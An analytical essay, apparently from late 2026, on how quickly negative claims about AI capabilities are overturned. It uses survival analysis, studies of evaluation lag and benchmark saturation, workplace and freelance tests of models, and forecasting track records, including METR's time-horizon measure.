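Three claims are missing because these rules don't work for them. SWE-bench had no human score, so its first result set no threshold for later models to pass. The claim that GPT-3 lacked theory of mind has no clear end date, because the model Kosinski first reported as succeeding largely failed his own stricter test. Apple's claim about the larger River Crossing puzzles was never true, so there is no duration to measure.

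The board-game row is based on a 2026 paper by Rada and Lisý. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* tested recent models on three of the simple games in which GPT-4 had lost every match. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 made no mistakes in Nim and almost none in tic-tac-toe. From the starting position in that test, a perfect Nim player always wins when it moves second, so the old result no longer holds for Nim.

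But none of the three models won any of its ten games of Connect Four against the search program, and on average they lost after making about ten moves. The program simulated 5,000 continuations per move, five times as many as in the 2024 test, and ten games are too few to rule out a win rate as high as 28%. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost quickly at a game much simpler than chess, where its rating is above 2000. So even the broad claim that models aren't competitive in games without luck or hidden information is better described as "qualified" than "overturned".

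### Estimating a typical life

The 14 claims that have been overturned lasted a median of 7 months. That figure is too low as an estimate for all 19, because it leaves out the five that still stand. The claim about websites, for example, has lasted at least 41 months, but we don't know how long it will last in total. Statisticians call such an observation censored, as when a patient is still alive at the end of a medical study.

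The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses censored observations for as long as they last. For each month in which a claim fell, let n be the number of claims that had lasted at least that long and were still under observation, and let d be the number that fell. The share that survived that month is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the estimated chance that a claim lasts longer than t months:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every month up to t in which a claim fell

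| Month | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 | 0.947 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 0.944 | 89.5% |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.882 | 78.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 0.933 | 73.7% |
| 5 | 14 | 1 | 0.929 | 68.4% |
| 6 | 13 | 1 | 0.923 | 63.2% |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 0.917 | 57.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 52.1% |
| 11 | 9 | 1 | 0.889 | 46.3% |
| 13 | 8 | 1 | 0.875 | 40.5% |
| 23 | 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 32.4% |
| 27 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 24.3% |
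| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.667 | 16.2% |

Between months 8 and 10, n drops by two because one claim fell and the poker claim, which is only nine months old, can't be counted at month 10.

The estimated median life of a claim is 11 months, when S(t) first drops below 50%. The 95% interval would run from about 5 to 27 months even if the 19 claims were a random sample, but they were hand-picked. They also aren't independent, since one model, o1-preview, ended two of them in September 2024.

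The median also depends heavily on when we count a claim as ended. If we count a claim as ended only when it is overturned, and stop observing it once someone qualifies it, the median rises to 27 months. This method is also flawed, because claims that have already failed under some conditions are probably more likely than others to be overturned later.

Splitting the sample leaves very few claims in each group. The median is 10 months for the four persuasion claims and 11 months for the six claims about planning and computer work, counting the security test and the Tower of Hanoi. The curve for the five game claims doesn't fall below half until month 30, and by then it depends on just two claims. The three deception claims are too few for a useful median.

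We can't calculate a separate Kaplan–Meier estimate for each cause of failure, because claims that still stand can't be assigned a cause. Among the claims that fell, the eight disproved by new models lasted a median of 9 months, and the five disproved by prompting or scaffolding lasted a median of 4 months. This difference makes sense, because critics can try a new prompt the day a paper appears but have to wait for a new model. With so few claims, though, it could easily be due to chance.

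### Out of date on arrival

The times above are measured from publication, but by then the tested model may already be old. Bowman checked ten randomly chosen papers that analyzed pretrained language models at the 2021 meeting of NAACL, a major language-technology conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. A similar check of another conference, EMNLP, later that year found a lag of two years.

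That was long enough to change the conclusions completely. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Bowman points out that researchers could usually have run the same analysis on newer models of this kind without modifying it.

Negative claims now last for less time. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared or tested language models, many of them medical. The median age of the newest model in each, at the time of publication, rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. Developers also release models faster than they used to. In 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor.

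Peer review explains only part of the delay. In journal articles with usable dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took a median of another 137 days. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for review, covered models with a median age of 218 days.

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), a larger study of medical papers, shows the same trend. The average lag grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026, and would have reached nearly three years if researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of model families. So researchers did switch to newer models, but too slowly to stop the lag from growing.

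Age is an imperfect measure, since a new model can be weak and an old one can still be among the best. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) instead measured how far each paper's best model trailed the strongest one available at the time of testing. They used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, larger than the 7.9 points by which Claude 3.7 Sonnet trails Claude Opus 4.5.

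That figure depends on a guess about when the tests took place, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a rated model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than most, so the gap for a typical paper could lie between the two figures. Under every assumption they tried, the gap grew each year.

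Papers with negative conclusions did not use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but the lag weakens negative conclusions more. Newer models can usually do what an old model could, but an old model's failure is weak evidence about what newer ones can do. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

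The chess claim in the table, from *ChessArena*, was out of date by the time it appeared in print. It held for only two months after the paper's first version, until Gemini 3 Pro came out. In July 2026, the conference version's abstract still stated that "no model beats Maia-1100". This was true of the 13 models in the experiment but had been false of models in general for about eight months.

Even the first version was open to dispute. A month before it appeared, Chessdom (2025) reported an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3, but *ChessArena* ranked o3 below Maia-1100. The two tests used different formats and scales, so the results don't clearly contradict each other.

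A review adds another delay because it appears after the studies it covers. The quiz study *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) went against the average in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, and it had been public for seven months when the meta-analysis appeared. If we counted only until the first contrary result, the claim that models persuade no better than people would have lasted zero months instead of six.

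However, an old result isn't necessarily wrong. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, notes that a 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence about the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark can mislead if it doesn't report the software around the model. None of these studies of lag reran the old tests on new models, so they don't show how many conclusions would change.

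### Which claims get into the record

People who build benchmarks look for tasks that models currently fail. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who heads Epoch's benchmarking team, argues that a benchmark can be made wherever someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails. Such tasks are often just beyond what models can do, so many claims that models can't do them are bound to become false soon. We can infer little from this about tasks that are much further beyond models' abilities.

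Some test sets take this to an extreme by including only questions that a particular model gets wrong. Bowman points out that anyone could build such a set for any model that makes mistakes, and the model would score zero on it no matter how capable it was. The 23 BIG-Bench tasks in the table had a milder form of this problem, because researchers chose them based on where models had failed.

Other claims become false before anyone can publish them. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, expected MirrorCode to be very hard for models. In this benchmark, models must rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. They mastered many of the early tasks while he was still working on it. Failures that disappear this quickly never become published claims, so looking only at published claims overstates how long failures usually last.

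The choice of claims for the table probably has the opposite effect, because dramatic reversals attract replies, retests and news stories, while claims that remain true get little attention. If the table missed just ten claims that are two years old and still true, adding them would raise the estimated median from 11 months to 27.

A lack of retests, by contrast, can make claims seem to last longer than they do. The claim about nine little-known games has lasted 30 months, but no one has published a retest on newer models, even though models have improved greatly at other games. Such gaps in testing are common. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a 2022 count of 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, of which only 51% had results from three or more points in time. The Kaplan–Meier estimate can't correct for missing retests, because it assumes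 that someone would have noticed if a standing claim had failed.

### How long benchmarks stay useful

Studies of saturation cover many more tests than the table does, but they measure when a benchmark stops distinguishing between models, not when a claim fails. Models can pass the human score long before a benchmark saturates, and they can also cluster at a low score without having mastered the task.

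*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in the scores. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. The share was 43% among benchmarks up to two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that many benchmarks stop being useful early, while others last for years. However, the sample overrepresents benchmarks that stayed in use, because most of those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports to qualify.

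The lifespans of robotics benchmarks have been closer to those in the table. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) counts a benchmark as saturated once the best system can be expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of its tasks. Benchmarks that were hard at release reached this point within 7 to 21 months. On RoboDojo, the newest, the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least half the time rose from 11% to 44% in four months.

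The host of Epoch AI's podcast estimates that most language model benchmarks last only months and the best ones a year or two. Burnham's example of a durable benchmark is GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from late 2023 that lasted about two years. It was unusually expensive to make because experts also had to test each other's questions.

A harder test may not stay useful for longer if it also takes longer to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR employee, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of the tasks METR uses to measure the length of tasks agents can complete. Adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours, with two people attempting each one, would require at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time. According to the post, models may master such a benchmark before it is finished.

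## Which negative claims have held up?

A negative claim that still holds when recent models are tested is better evidence of a real limit than one nobody has retested. Most of the claims that have held up this way are about whole pieces of professional work, which a person has to judge.

### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt with no human help.

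Epoch graded the results by hand against a list of what it expects from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of these requirements on average. Epoch could hand over the task only if the score were 100%, and it would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Human researchers have made much the same mistake. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

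*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reached the same verdict in November, finding that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

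The claim still holds, but it could soon become false. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average score rose by 17 points in under a month. A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time will meet all ten only 14% of the time, but raising the rate for each requirement to 95% raises the rate for all ten to 60%. Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, so "none on any task" partly reflects which tasks Epoch kept.

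### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. The benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's summary of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

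*Remote Labor Index* reported that the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects, and described performance as "near the floor". United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the result as a 97% failure rate and listed scores of 2.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.7% for GPT-5.

By July 2026 the best score was about 16%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, while The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and the newsletter Import AI (2026) give 16.1%. The Center also tested an automated judge, which it had tuned to agree with human evaluators on four earlier models:

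| Model | Success according to people | Success according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Not reported |

The judge ranked the models well but made the newer ones look two to three times as successful as they were. To check a project properly, the judge would have to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which is one of the things agents do worst. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures.

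Better scaffolding probably explains some of the rise. The Center let the newer models operate graphical programs, gave them up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticized the work until the first one fixed it. It did not report rerunning an old model with these changes. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, so the model matters too. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because its tokens cost more.

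The claim that agents are near the floor was therefore overturned after about nine months. The claim that they fail most freelance projects still stands. They failed about 84% of them in July, before the release of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Epoch's workplace tests still gave the outdated figure of 2.5% as the best score.

Even a high score would leave open whether AI models could do many jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas many jobs are neither.

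### Judging research ideas

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only judgments a researcher felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs.

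The best model, Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The human baseline was 77%, estimated by comparing the researchers' judgments with other researchers' scores. Agreement was 83% among the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have been no better than chance. However, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those are a subset of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question focus too much on how directly each one answers it. That suggests a bad criterion, which a better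 prompt might correct, more than a complete lack of judgment.

Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance, although both were among the best on general agentic benchmarks. General progress therefore doesn't seem to carry over reliably to this test, but 92 pairs are too few to rank the models.

The claim that models judge such proposals worse than experts still holds, but the test measures only agreement with researchers, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that both the researchers and Fable 5 had too little to work with. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. An easy next test would be to let the model search the web and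 reason at length.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of a related skill, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. It would give more precise scores, though its labels also come from reviewers' opinions. Epoch's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) makes a broader negative claim about research, answering its title question with "No" on what Owen calls early evidence.

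### Code that passes the tests

Models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs graded by automated tests. That overturned the claim that models can't repair real software, but the maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts want more than passing tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They also reviewed changes written by people, so that METR could adjust for how often maintainers turn down good work. According to a summary by daily.dev, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Maintainers objected to poor code quality and to changes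 that broke other parts of the project, and some changes didn't fix the original problem.

This can be true even though OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tests reject correct solutions, because a test can be too strict about one detail, such as the exact wording of an error message, and check nothing else about the code. OpenAI had also removed the worst tasks from the version METR used.

METR does not describe its result as a fundamental limit. The agents had no chance to read the maintainer's comments and try again, as a human developer would after a rejection. The finding therefore still stands for first drafts by those agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Applying the same discount to the 93.9% that Claude Mythos Preview scored in April 2026 would be a guess.

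### Are developers slower with AI?

METR also ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks from their own work. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took about 20% longer when developers could use AI. They had expected it to save them time, and afterward they still believed it had.

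From the start, METR suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for future models. It said so in a post on how it communicates its results, where it also described the developers' poor estimates as a more reliable finding than the slowdown (METR, 2025).

A second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first experiment now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly shows that AI saves time, but both rule out another 20% slowdown.

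The real benefit may be larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer holds back every task on which it helps, the experiment will find no benefit.

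METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal of AI's current effect. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found time savings of 5% to 25% depending on the context, but it could only reanalyze the tasks that developers submitted, not the ones they withheld. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that avoids this problem by asking people how much faster AI makes them, but the first experiment found that people are bad at estimating this.

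The 2025 result is still good evidence about those developers and those tools. It no longer holds as a claim about AI in general, although nobody has a good estimate to replace it. The correction has also spread more slowly than the original result. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* describes the slowdown as having been "all over the place" and says its writer came across METR's February update only later.

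### What do the surviving claims have in common?

A popular explanation is that models improve fastest where a program can grade the answer. A developer can then train a model on huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Paying experts to judge every attempt would be too slow and expensive, especially for work such as a research plan, which may take months to prove good or bad.

This predicts that claims about tasks with automatic grading should fall and claims about tasks that need human judgment should survive. The record is more mixed:

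| Task | Can a program grade it? | Human or software standard | Have models reached it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using desktop programs | Yes | Computer science students | Yes |
| Planning problems | Yes | Leading planning programs | Yes |
| Connect Four | Yes | Search program | No |
| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | Yes | Top players | No |
| Text persuasion | No | Elite debaters | Yes |
| Basic charts | No | Epoch employee | Usually |
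| Freelance projects | No | Paid professional | On about 16% |
| Choosing research proposals | No | Safety researchers | No |

Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to finish it to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. But at the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top players. Wins are recorded automatically, so a lack of automatic grading can't explain the gap.

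Models can evidently improve at tasks that depend on human judgment, and persuasion is the clearest example. Only people can show whether an argument changed their minds, yet models have beaten world-champion debaters at persuading people in text conversations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, drawn from more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well models did on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. The results showed steady improvement across many kinds of task.

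The length of the work doesn't explain the pattern either. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

Automatic grading probably does lead to claims being disproved sooner, but part of the apparent effect comes from how researchers test. A program can grade a new model the day it comes out, while Epoch has to review each piece of work by hand, so claims about quality are retested less often. They also tend to be tested against a higher standard, since a client wants a finished product with no serious flaws, and Epoch and METR both judged a single attempt without letting the model respond to criticism. Some of these claims might turn out to be false if the model got one round of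 comments.

Other claims stand mainly because they are hard to test, such as the claim that AI persuasion has had no large effect outside experiments.

### Positive claims that failed

Claims that models can do something also age badly, often because of the same flaws in testing. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the bar exam that American lawyers must pass. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this ranking seemed to come from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, which made GPT-4 look better.

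GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile among July's test takers. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it beat only about 15% of those who passed. Its score was still high enough to pass, although Martínez also questioned how the essays were graded. The exaggeration came mainly from the choice of which test takers to compare GPT-4 with.

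In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system matched professional translators, based on raters who scored one sentence at a time. Within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare human and machine translations of whole articles in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, and the translators preferred the human versions. Raters who see only one sentence at a time can't catch some errors, such as the same name translated in two different ways.

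*Attaining the Unattainable?*, by Toral and colleagues, found another problem that year. Half of the Chinese test sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. The human translators did better than the machine on sentences originally written in Chinese.

Both positive claims were wrong, or at least badly overstated, when they appeared. The corrections apply to GPT-4 and a translation system from 2018, so they are not evidence that the models of 2026 are mediocre at law or translation, and citing them that way would be making a new negative claim based on old tests.

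## Did forecasters expect the claims to fall when they did?

People who claim that models can't do something often add a guess about how long that will last, such as "not for years". Some have written down dates and probabilities that can be checked. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly test scores would rise, sometimes by years. But some people overestimated the pace of progress, especially when they predicted how useful models would be outside a test.

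### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of competition math problems of which the best model at the time solved about 7%. Its creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models. At least one person told them the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

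That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created MATH, commissioned a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool per benchmark. The four included MATH and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from high school to professional level.

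For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The best models scored 50.3% and about 68%, both far in the tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters hadn't expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was surprisingly fast.

The limit that Hypermind's software put on how much uncertainty people could express doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who didn't complain of that limit on this question, was even further off. Steinhardt paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the 2022 score.

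The size of the error on MATH depended on luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the forecast closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast would have been about six points too high. The error on MMLU did not depend on Minerva's timing.

Forecasts for the following year were more accurate. Steinhardt published his own in July 2022, and the 2023 MATH score of 69.6% was slightly below what he expected. The Hypermind forecasters also did reasonably well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was again much too low. Progress was slower than they had predicted on only one of the four original benchmarks, a test of whether models can recognize images altered to fool them.

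### Virology on paper and at the bench

A bad forecast about ability can also distort an estimate of risk. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The median answer was after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

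The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model could match the top team by early 2026. The experts therefore saw the skill as an important warning sign, but most thought it was at least five years away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also reached another ability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

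The same institute later found the opposite error. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters expected:

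| Share of novices who would complete all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecaster overall | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded without models and four with them, which is far too few to show that models made any difference. The overall forecast implied about 20 successes in the group with models, so it was clearly too high. Forecasters also overestimated the group without models, so part of their error was overestimating what beginners could do on their own.

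A model can answer questions about a failed experiment better than virologists and still be little help to someone who has never handled cells. After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected, given how much models improved in 2026.

### A bet about a llama with a bell on its tail

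In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to put the right objects in the right places. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, often mixed up the parts of a scene. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to disappear "with a few months of future research". Vitor thought truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

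Alexander explained why he was confident in a post on Astral Codex Ten, *My Bet*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published simple questions that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander tried them on a later version of GPT-3, which correctly answered between five and seven of the nine questions GPT-2 had missed and about four and a half of the six the earlier version of GPT-3 had missed. He extrapolated from this pattern and didn't claim to know how image models would improve.

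The bet used five prompts, including one for "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail". On 1 June 2025, the best available model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. Gwern, the writer whose remark about sampling GPT-3 came up earlier, would settle any dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results over three years:

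| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Professional raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Professional raters |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

Alexander won, but his original guess of a few months was much too short. He declared victory in September 2022 after counting three correct prompts, but the raters allowed only one. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were also too optimistic. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but the answer was no. One miss at 90% doesn't prove that a crowd is badly calibrated, and this question also depended on how strict one team of raters would be.

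In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but denied that models had mastered the general problem of building a whole from its parts. He had a point, because in a harder test, now 18 months old, GPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key. The claim that image models can't combine objects correctly was therefore overturned for scenes like those in the bet but only weakened for more crowded ones.

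### METR's time horizon

Most forecasts about long tasks now use a measure from METR called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the human time t. In the notation that METR (2026) uses for its statistical model, the curve is equivalent to

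chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The model completes 80% of tasks of length h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which imply a β of about 0.8 and a chance of about 26% on an eight-hour task.

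If the horizon doubles every d months, the time it takes to grow from H to L is

months = d × log₂(L/H)

Going from one hour to eight hours takes three doublings. That is 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and 12 months if it doubles every four. Reaching a 40-hour working week from one hour would take about 37 months at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one.

The choice of d therefore matters a lot, and it depends on the years measured. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster recently. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original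 chart, but the original figure was seven months, and four months fits only the recent part of the trend.

The latest time horizon estimates are very uncertain. By March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

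### What the horizon leaves out

Some of the uncertainty comes from the estimates of how long people take on the tasks. For the version of the test released in January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

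Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extends the trend from the period when models were moving through the easier range may overestimate later progress.

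The more basic objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and can be graded by a program, unlike most work. When METR included work that needs judgment in its November update, models did badly. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizon with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam's estimates from the companies' data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, less than a hundredth as long. When he compares the same models, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

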